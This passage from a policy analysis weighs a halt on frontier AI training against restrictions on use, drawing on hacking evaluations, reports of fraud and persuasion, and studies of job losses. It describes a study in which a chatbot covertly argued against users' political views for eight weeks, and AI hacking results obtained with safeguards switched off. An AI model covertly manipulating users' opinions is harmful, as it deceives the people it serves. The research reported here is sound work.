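How much sooner depends partly on how many chips the policy would free. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top labs. Even if those labs moved all their research chips to serving users, the computing power available to users would not double. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leading labs have 40% of the world's AI computing power and use half of it for research, while everyone else uses three quarters of theirs to serve users. Out of every 100 units, the labs' customers then have 20 and other users have 45, for a total of 65. Moving the labs' research chips to customers would raise that total to 85, or by about 30%.

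People might not use that extra capacity, or they might use some of it for good, such as finding flaws in hospitals' software. But if the companies had to cut prices to find enough customers, some uses, including harmful ones, that were too expensive before would become worthwhile. The data center moratorium would avoid this problem, but Fist and colleagues object that it would also keep people from using new computing power to solve other problems.

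### Comparing a halt with a restriction on use

A calculation shows when a training halt would prevent more harm than a restriction on use. Let q be the harm per use of the next generation of models divided by that of the present one. If each use for fraud would do three times as much harm with the next generation as it does now, q is 3. All numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose there would be N harmful uses next year, each doing harm h with a present model and q × h with a next-generation model. Without a new policy, people switch to the next generation and the total harm is N × q × h. With a halt, they use present models and the total is N × h. The halt therefore averts a share 1 − 1/q of the harm that would occur without it.

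A use restriction lets the next generation appear but cuts its harmful use by a share r, so it averts that share of the harm. The halt averts a share 1 − 1/q, which is greater than r when q > 1/(1 − r). If the restriction cuts harmful use in half, r is 0.5 and the halt averts more harm only when q is above 2.

Suppose the halt frees enough chips to raise the use of old models by 30%. Total harm under the halt becomes 1.3 × N × h, and the share averted falls to 1 − 1.3/q.

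| Harm per use, next generation relative to present (q) | Averted by a halt | Averted by a halt that raises use of old models by 30% | Averted by a restriction that halves use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | −30% | 50% |
| 1.3 | 23% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 57% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 87% | 50% |

When q is 1.3, the halt averts 23% of the harm at best, and none if the freed chips raise the use of old models by 30%. When q is 3, the halt averts more harm than the restriction in both cases. The minus sign in the first row means the halt increases harm, because people use equally harmful models more often.

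A government could also do both. If q is 3, a halt combined with a restriction that halves the use of present models would avert 83%, provided the halt didn't increase use.

Falling prices raise use with or without a halt, so they affect this comparison less than one might expect. Suppose criminals steal $100 million a year with present models, and lower prices quadruple their use over two years. They would then steal $400 million a year with a halt, or $520 million with the next generation of models and a q of 1.3. The halt would still avert 23% of the later harm, but voters who had expected it to reduce fraud would see fraud quadruple.

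A halt averts less harm if existing models keep improving. If post-training and better scaffolding made present models 20% more harmful per use during the halt, and q is 1.3, the halt would avert only 1 − 1.2/1.3, or about 8%, of the harm. The next generation might also attract more users than the present one, in which case q should be larger, because the halt would prevent those extra uses too.

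The calculation leaves out the benefits of the next generation of models, which a halt delays for everyone. A narrow restriction preserves most of those benefits unless it also blocks many honest users, as an overly strict misuse filter would.

Evasion also matters because r counts only the harmful use that actually stops. An insurer with a legal department would probably obey a rule on automated claims decisions, but a gang running romance scams would ignore any rule it could. If a restriction stopped only a fifth of the gang's activity, a halt would do better whenever q was above 1.25. People can evade a halt too, by training abroad or in secret.

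New models may also help defenders, which a count of harmful uses would miss. If the next generation made each attack on a hospital 30% more damaging but let hospitals stop half of the attacks, total harm would fall to 65% of its present level. A halt would then leave patients worse off than continued development would. In biology, where defense is harder, a new generation could well increase total harm.

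Finally, q is undefined for a harm that present models can't cause at all, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. A halt averts all of that harm for as long as it prevents anyone from building a model that could cause it, while the restriction in the table averts only half. But such a model might be small and specialized, as Newsom warned. Pilz and colleagues note that an early version of AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a hundredth of what the MIRI draft would let anyone use without permission.

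## Which kinds of misuse depend on the newest models

Halting training does little about misuse that existing models already support well, but it can prevent misuse that requires a model nobody has built yet. Hacking, fraud and political persuasion differ greatly in how much they depend on new models.

*Marginal risk is* the harm people can do with a model beyond what they could already do with resources such as older models, ordinary software, search engines and human accomplices. If a con artist could have written an equally good email himself, the model that wrote it for him added no marginal risk, even though the victim lost her savings.

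The marginal risk of a model depends on who uses it. A model may save an experienced hacker only an afternoon but may let an amateur carry out an attack for the first time. The marginal risk also shrinks over time, because once someone publishes an equivalent model, attackers can use that instead. The danger to victims remains, but withdrawing the original model would no longer reduce it.

### Hacking tests across model generations

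The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In one kind of test, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve hidden data. No model completed an expert-level task of this kind before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, succeeded on such tasks 73% of the time.

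AISI also simulates whole networks, where a model must chain many steps. An attack on The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company network, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates industrial equipment. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the hardest network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports the May results below.

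| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
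| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

The jumps from "none" are a little misleading. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, so a skilled person might have been able to complete the rest. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. For Zero Energy, the testers switched off the Astra models' safeguards, so the result is a better guide to what someone with a stolen copy might do than to what a customer could do.

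Still, progress has been faster than AISI expected. In November 2025 it estimated that hacking capability was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, though this may have been a one-time jump.

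A training halt would not have prevented all of this improvement. AISI found that Mythos Preview got further the more text it was allowed to process, up to the test's limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker with more money could get more out of the same model. The better version, from May, came a month after the first. If Anthropic produced it by post-training, a halt that covered only pretraining would have allowed it too.

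Suppose a gang with no hacking skills attacks a small company with a network like The Last Ones. In April 2026, Opus 4.6 would have gotten the gang about halfway through the attack, while an unrestricted copy of Mythos Preview would have finished it three times in ten. The copy's marginal risk was therefore about 30 percentage points. But according to AISI, open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by only four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. At that lag, the gang could have downloaded a rough equivalent of Mythos Preview sometime between August and November. After that, keeping Mythos Preview from the gang would have done little to protect the company, which needed to fix its network.

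A bank with a network like Zero Energy was in a different position in December. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and the Astra models succeeded, so nearly all of the risk from an unrestricted copy of Astra was additional to the risk from earlier models. Halting training before Astra would have prevented that added risk, but a halt now could only prevent the risk that Astra's successors would add.

Some dangerous abilities may exist only in the newest models. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public and withheld the details. Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that major technology companies were urging organizations to adopt stronger protection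 sooner. If older models could have found these weaknesses, someone would probably have announced them already.

### What attackers used in the fall of 2026

Most attackers seem to have managed without the newest models. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. It had earlier forecast that AI would lead to more attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes.

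The FBI issued a similar warning on December 5 about hacking campaigns since at least October against governments, police and critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). Much of the warning concerned ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing a network's security, which attackers adopted within weeks of its release in July. A person sets a goal, and the software plans the steps and carries them out against many targets at once. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the software.

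ARTEX is scaffolding, so someone could write a better version of it during a training halt. The FBI calls the AI used in these attacks "super intelligence", which makes them sound like the work of the newest models, but a Trump administration executive order requires that term in place of "artificial intelligence".

ARTEX is also hard to withdraw. It disappeared from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on October 8 after reports of abuse. A count through November 24 found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. This shows that copies kept spreading, but the count doesn't measure criminal use because some of the panels belong to researchers and security testers.

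The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) agreed that such tools change the tempo of attacks but not the technique. Tempo still matters, because a hospital that installs fixes once a month was reasonably safe from an old technique when attackers took weeks to use it, but is less safe when they take a day. Microsoft reported that a group aligned with the Chinese state used ARTEX to try to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' cloud systems, and that in several attacks it gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organization. Sophos, which sells security software, describes in *AI Security 2026* (2026) one flaw that attackers exploited within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration.

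For a state-backed group that could already hack, the marginal risk of AI is mostly this extra speed and reach. The marginal risk may be larger for amateurs. In a summary of Anthropic's first year of misuse reports, the law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote that AI had let people with little skill match the technical level of far more capable attackers. Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and serious attackers may use other models to avoid being seen.

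Lawfare describes an outside evaluation in which the open-weight model Kimi 2.5 performed competitively on structured security tasks with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both less than three months older. Kimi was worse at discovering and exploiting flaws. Cheap open models may therefore be good enough for familiar attacks on neglected systems, while attackers looking for undiscovered flaws still benefit from the newest models.

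The evidence on real attacks is limited. The FBI gave no incident count, and CISA said only that it had responded to "numerous" incidents, without separating attempts from break-ins. Sophos notes that investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, much less which model. Access is also resold, so some attackers may have been using recent closed models through other people's accounts. Better checks on customers might stop that, but a training halt would leave those accounts open.

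Earlier frontier training may still have contributed to the attacks of 2026. A worldwide halt in early 2025, before any model could complete one of AISI's expert tasks, might have prevented many of them, but a halt in December 2026 would leave the attackers with everything they are using. The NCSC seems to have considered both time scales. A week after calling the current attacks unoriginal, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) in response to the Zero Energy result.

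### Fraud and cloned voices

Many of the best-known AI frauds imitate a particular person, and this kind of fraud began well before today's frontier models. In 2019, the head of a British energy company transferred about €220,000 after a phone call from someone who sounded like his boss in Germany. The company's insurer attributed the voice to AI. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues.

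Voice cloning generally relies on specialized speech models, much as sexual deepfakes rely on image generators. Making a language model better at mathematics doesn't make cloned voices more convincing. By January 2023, Microsoft researchers had built a speech model that could imitate a person from a three-second recording. Such models typically need far less computation to train than a frontier language model, so a cap on training computation aimed at frontier models could easily miss them.

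Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center grew faster in the two years before ChatGPT was widely available than in the two years after. They rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $6.9 billion in 2021 and $10.3 billion in 2022, increases of about 64% and 49%. After ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, they rose to $12.5 billion in 2023 and $16.6 billion in 2024, increases of about 21% and 33%. If fraud depended heavily on the newest language models, we might expect losses to grow faster as the models improved.

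These totals show that losses were already growing fast without chatbots and did not obviously follow the release of new models. They don't show that AI leaves fraud unchanged, because they cover all kinds of internet crime, and cryptocurrency scams alone could have hidden a large effect of AI. They also end before criminals had the much more capable agents of 2026.

Newer models could matter more in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid 2,888 people to have a text conversation and then let them give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some talked with one of 18 professional fundraisers and others with Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude by 21.

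Participants risked at most £1 on a donation to Save the Children, a real charity, whereas a scam victim has to trust a stranger with far more, often over weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues found no remaining effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later, but that would matter little to a scammer who had already been paid.

The experiment suggests that a model could replace many of the people who now type messages for romance scams. But Opus 4.6 is already on the market, so this danger comes more from wider and cheaper use than from the next training run. A newer model might run an entire fraud for months without human help. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions state-linked groups that use AI to build false identities and get hired as technology workers in Western companies. These groups still rely on people for much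 of the deception, which a more capable agent might carry out alone.

### Political persuasion in experiments

Researchers have tested political persuasion across model sizes more carefully than they have tested fraud. In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a debater or an AI model, and rated it again. Most conversations lasted about 15 minutes.

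The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. The models moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and in a later experiment, 5.9 points further than 19 professional canvassers did. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

The models' main advantage was the amount they could write. They averaged 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly human speed and length, their lead over debaters with extra coaching fell to zero. The effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

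Earlier experiments tested whether larger models are more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 short messages on American political issues and showed the messages to 25,982 people. The frontier models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth their size. Most of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which even small models now do.

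Model size mattered somewhat more in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain, covering 707 issues. A tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of 1.59 points in persuasion. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. At that rate of 1.59 points per tenfold increase, gaining 3.5 points from size alone would take about 160 times as much computation (10^(3.5/1.59)).

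The same researchers then had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a specially trained version of GPT-4o pick the most persuasive one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The Llama model took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, less than the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴. So even under a strict halt, inspectors could approve training a similar model, and people could keep using the original.

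Suppose a conversation with a present model moves opinion by 10 points and the next generation uses ten times the computation. The new model would move opinion by about 11.6 points. If harm is proportional to the change in opinion, q, the relative harm per use, would be about 1.16, and a halt would avert about 14% of the harm. Post-training alone could offset that reduction, as the two versions of GPT-4o show.

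### Persuasion outside the laboratory

The participants in these experiments had agreed to have a political conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. The study divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

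The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Most of the difference probably comes from attention, since a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument they didn't ask for. A more capable model might not be much better at holding their attention.

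Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher, also thinks attention is the main obstacle. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That's a useful saving for a campaign, but far smaller than one would expect if writing the messages were the only expense.

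Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the November midterm elections and found very little. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of the people targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand people targeted. Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for around 90% of at least $187 million in AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls predicted. This is weaker evidence, because an advertisement is not a conversation and many other things decide an election.

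Newer models can also be harder to misuse. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Several frontier models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories. Propagandists, like scammers, can still use older models.

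### Where each argument holds

The mismatch argument is right about cloned voices and largely right about political persuasion. Existing models can do both, small models are often good enough, and political persuasion is limited mainly by how much attention people pay to it. The argument probably holds for most fraud too, though the evidence is poorer, and an agent that could run long frauds alone would weaken the argument. It also holds for attacks that use known techniques on neglected systems, which seem to account for most of what the British and American agencies saw in the fall.

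The next-generation argument holds for attacking well-defended networks, finding new flaws, and perhaps breaking encryption, because one generation of models has been able to do things the previous one could not. It probably also holds for biological weapons, since more capable models could help people who lack the expertise.

For hacking, however, the attacks that depend on the newest models keep changing. An attack that requires a frontier model this winter may need only a free, downloadable model by next summer. A worldwide halt on training more capable models would prevent attacks that require them, but it wouldn't stop existing attacks from becoming possible with free models.

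## Whether job losses follow new models or their adoption

A model can take over a claims clerk's work only if it is able to do the work and her employer uses it. A training halt affects what models are able to do but has little effect on whether employers use them.

If the pace of adoption limits job losses, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, losses should grow gradually, appear mainly at companies that use AI, and continue after a halt to training. If model capability limits them, losses should jump soon after a much better model comes out and level off once developers stop training new ones. Economists now have more than three years of data to compare with these predictions.

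### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of harm comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month through June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by *exposure*, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 employed at the start). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

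Employers produced this shortfall mostly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. So an experienced claims clerk may be fairly safe for now, while a 23-year-old who would have become her colleague is not hired.

The timing fits adoption better than capability. The shortfall was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by almost half a percentage point a month over the first 32 months and slightly more slowly over the next 11. AI agents reached many workplaces in those later months, and we might expect the shortfall to have grown faster if capability had been limiting job losses. Individual models could still have effects that don't show up in a smooth trend, though, if some companies respond to a new model in a month and others take two years.

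AI may not have caused the shortfall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that youth employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for interest rates hardly changed this gap, but adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cut it to 9 points, with only weak statistical evidence that any gap remained. That adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since AI could be harming these occupations because they rely on what people learn in college. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) disputes the timing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found some divergence before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused.

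Freelancers may feel the effect of a new model much sooner, because a client can stop hiring them without reorganizing anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform where, four months after ChatGPT came out, writing jobs had fallen 2% and writers' monthly earnings 5.2%. Other research found that freelance demand for machine learning programming rose 24%. A halt would therefore probably protect freelancers from the next model sooner than it would protect a large insurer's staff.

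### Firms that adopted chatbots in Denmark

Comparing employers that use AI with similar ones that don't tests the adoption argument more directly. Humlum and Vestergaard did this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), using Denmark because they could link survey answers there to government records of pay and hours. Their late-2024 survey covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including clerical work, customer support and software development.

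"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" compared adopters with non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived. It found no effect on average earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and its estimates ruled out effects larger than 2%. Most chatbot users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job.

Denmark had the same decline in early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI as the United States. But Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut young workers' jobs any more than other workplaces. This is evidence against adoption as the cause of the decline, and the strongest evidence in these studies that something besides AI was responsible.

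The comparison between adopters and non-adopters is limited in two ways. The records end in December 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks. The comparison would also miss any effect that the two groups shared. For example, an insurer that hasn't bought any AI might stop recruiting because it expects to buy some next year, or because a rival with AI has taken its customers.

### What happened as models improved

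In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, revised November 2026), Dominski, Boes and Lee tested the role of capability more closely. They divided recent AI into four stages: older machine learning, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. For each stage, they had language models from three companies score from 0 to 100 how much of each occupation's work AI could do. The average occupation scored about 12 at the first stage, then 27, 36 and 45.

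They compared these scores with the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Between early 2023 and early 2026, total employment did not change detectably in the occupations whose scores rose most. But a 12-point larger rise in the score, roughly the difference between an average office job and an average computer job, was associated with about 8% fewer workers under 30. The same comparison for the years before ChatGPT showed no such decline.

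The decline among young workers shows some sign of a jump. It was about 3% for the three years ending in late 2025 and about 8% for the three years ending in early 2026, when agents were coming into wide use at work. A jump fits the capability argument, but each estimate has a margin of error of about five points, so much of the difference could be chance. Dominski and colleagues caution that two quarters of data aren't enough to separate the effect of agents from whatever else happened in early 2026.

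The occupations behind the decline fit neither prediction very well. AI's abilities improved most in computer and mathematical jobs, and about four in five programmers and software developers use it at work, but these jobs account for only 2% of the estimated decline. Office and administrative jobs account for 42%, and customer service representatives alone for about a quarter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a possible reason in records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. Youth employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to the model, but not where they mostly use it for help with their own work.

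Dominski and colleagues also found that the decline was steepest among young people without a college degree, who have received much less attention than unemployed graduates. The unemployment rate for these young people did not rise, which again suggests that fewer people were entering exposed occupations rather than that more were losing their jobs. By contrast, the number of graduates aged 30 to 49 working in exposed occupations rose, yet unemployment among graduates who had last worked in these occupations also rose, by about half a percentage point.

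Researchers still disagree about how much of this decline to attribute to AI. Dominski and colleagues cite studies of Nordic records that found AI had little effect on young workers, and other studies that attribute the decline to remote work. When they adjusted for how common remote work was in each occupation, the decline shrank by up to half. They also found that companies and workers tended to adopt AI more in occupations where its abilities had grown more, with a correlation of about 0.7. Comparing occupations therefore can't easily show whether capability or adoption matters more. Nobody has yet repeated the Danish comparison of employers using data from the period since AI agents came into use.

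### The layoffs that employers blame on AI

Politicians more often cite layoffs. Ocasio-Cortez's figure of more than 54,000 for 2025 matches a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Fortune (2026) gives the exact number as 54,836, under 5% of the roughly 1.2 million job cuts that American employers announced in 2025.

The number has since grown a great deal. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). But total cuts fell by 41% from the same months of 2025, largely because the federal government had cut so many jobs that year (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). AI's share would therefore have grown somewhat even if the number of AI layoffs had stayed the same.

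The firm counts announced plans and sorts them by the reason employers give, so it doesn't measure what caused each cut, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out. A company that has hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient with AI. Some plans also extend over years. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

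Employers gave a very different account to New York State, which since March 2025 has asked companies to tick a box if automation contributed to a mass layoff. In roughly the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. A company might leave the box empty to avoid questions, just as it might mention AI to impress investors, so the number of layoffs caused by AI is probably somewhere between what the two accounts suggest.

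The monthly figures are too erratic to support either prediction. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, about 8,700 in August, September and October combined, and 20,992 in November. Companies surely didn't stop using AI in August, and models didn't get worse. A few large announcements can cause swings like these.

Which companies blame AI for job cuts may be more informative than how many jobs they cut. Technology companies made most of these announcements earlier in the year, but in November consumer goods makers and insurers also blamed AI and tied the cuts to long-term plans, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons that month, the most on record, and Allstate is planning cuts as part of an AI efficiency program. This looks like ordinary companies gradually putting existing models to use,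 which would threaten jobs such as claims clerk even if no one trained a better model.

People can also lose their jobs because of AI even if it does none of their work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said of the April count that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was taking the money for them (quoted in CME Group, 2026). A technology company might, for instance, lay off 2,000 people to pay for a data center. A training halt could prevent some of these layoffs by making the data center less urgent, an effect that neither prediction includes.

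The layoff count leaves out people who were never hired, the main group that the payroll and household data suggest AI is harming. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley proposed a law requiring major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs (Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025)), which would have the same gap. Senators later asked for federal surveys to add questions about AI and about the occupations and wages of new hires (Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026)), which would do more to close it. The usual official figures show no crisis, with unemployment at 4.1% in October 2026, but a national average can easily hide what happens to 22-year-olds in a few occupations.

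### How well models do paid work

Newer models do much better than older ones on tests of real work tasks. In OpenAI's GDPval, a model and an experienced professional each do the same task, such as writing a legal brief or a care plan, and other professionals judge the results without knowing which is which. GPT-4o, from 2024, matched or beat the professional about 12% of the time. By September 2025 the best model did so nearly half the time, and that December GPT-5.2 reached about 71%.

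The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is much harder because it uses entire freelance projects, including architectural designs and animations. When it was published in October 2025, the best AI agent completed only 2.5% of the projects well enough for a client to accept, although models could by then do about half of GDPval's well-defined tasks as well as a professional.

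Epoch AI tested six newer models in November 2026 on tasks from its own research and analysis. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Epoch's staff graded the work against that standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center.

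A model can lead to job losses even if its work falls short of an employee's standard. If one analyst can correct a model's drafts as fast as three analysts used to write them, the employer may not replace the other two when they leave. But an 82% average is still a problem if the client needs every report to be right, and a manager who has seen a model stop at its first attempt, as Epoch did, may reasonably wait for a better model.

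This makes the two bottlenecks harder to separate. Suppose an insurer refuses to let a model settle claims because it gets one in twenty wrong. An economist would record slow adoption, but the insurer might adopt the next model within months if it got only one in a thousand wrong. In that case, adoption is slow partly because capability is limited, and a halt to training would save more jobs than the adoption argument implies.

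### The jobs still at risk after a halt

Official surveys suggest that many companies have barely started using AI. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% the year before. Among large companies, 55% did. The US Census Bureau estimated from its survey that 3.7% of American companies used AI to produce goods or services in the fall of 2023, and about 9% in mid-2025.

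Workers have adopted generative AI faster than their employers. In the American surveys that Dominski and colleagues used, which ran from August 2025 to May 2026, the share of workers who said they used it on the job averaged 45% across occupations and ranged from 5% to 87%. Many of them presumably use it occasionally, without their employer having changed anything. In Denmark, about 40% of workers in exposed occupations had used a chatbot at work even when their employer neither encouraged it nor provided one, but only about 7% did so daily. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided them and trained people to use them, the shares were 93% and 28%.

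Companies therefore still give people a large amount of work that existing models could do, and a halt to training would not reduce that amount. Suppose models can do 40% of the work of claims departments, and insurers have so far handed over a quarter of that, or 10% of all the work. If training halts today and insurers hand over three quarters of what models can do while the halt lasts, the share of work that claims clerks have lost would triple to 30%.

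If there were no halt and the next generation could do 60% of the work, insurers that handed over three quarters of that would be giving AI 45% of the total. The halt therefore saves a third of the work that clerks would eventually have lost. These numbers are invented, and clerks who lose work might keep their jobs if their insurer gives them other things to do. But the calculation shows how a halt can limit total losses even though they keep growing after it.

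The limit a halt puts on capability may matter a great deal, judging by how much capability rose over the last few generations. Dominski and colleagues compiled exposure scores in which 8% of work tasks reached 50 out of 100 at the chatbot stage, compared with 41% at the agent stage. If a strict worldwide halt had begun in early 2023 and had also prevented developers from turning chatbots into agents, most of the tasks in that 41% might never have become exposed. The three language models' scores differed most for agents, so the 41% is uncertain. Still, anyone who says a halt can't protect jobs has to explain why capping capability in early 2023 would have made no difference.

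Halting training now would protect customer service jobs less than jobs such as research, because existing models can already do much of the work in customer service but still fall short in research. Epoch AI's analysts would probably benefit more than the claims clerk, whose job would also remain at risk as computing gets cheaper and the capacity to run agents grows.

### Limits that unions have won

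Some workers have limited adoption directly, without restricting what companies may build. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts ratified a six-year contract in February 2025 that bars fully automated terminals and equipment. Employers can still introduce semi-automated machines, subject to staffing rules.

The West Coast is a rough comparison, because a different union there has let employers automate since 2008 in return for other benefits. The country's most automated container terminals are in Los Angeles and Long Beach. That suggests the eastern ban does restrict what employers build, although high land prices and heavy traffic also gave the California ports more reason to automate. It is harder to say how many jobs the ban has saved, because a port that doesn't automate may lose ships to one that does.

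Hollywood's writers won terms on generative AI in the contract that ended their 2023 strike. A studio could not treat AI-generated text as source material, so it could not have a model draft a script and then pay a writer less for adapting it. It also could not require writers to use AI, and it had to tell them if material it gave them was AI-generated. Writers could use AI themselves if the studio agreed. The contract left open whether studios could train models on writers' scripts.

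These terms protect the pay and credit of writers whom studios hire, but they don't require studios to hire any. The writers' union counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the season before. Most of that drop probably came from the strike and from studios ordering fewer shows, which makes any effect of the AI terms nearly impossible to detect.

For the workers they cover, both contracts have an advantage over a training halt because they apply to existing technology as well as future technology. The dockworkers' ban is mostly about cranes and vehicles, so a halt on frontier models would do little for them. But only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and a 23-year-old whom an insurer never hired has no contract to enforce.

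### Why employers find it hard to hold back alone

An employer that wants to keep its staff may feel that its competitors leave it no choice. In *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's* (Dunham, 2026), Anna Tavis, who teaches human capital management at New York University, calls this a prisoner's dilemma. She thinks a company that stops using AI while its competitors continue is basically surrendering, and that only the government can regulate every company at once.

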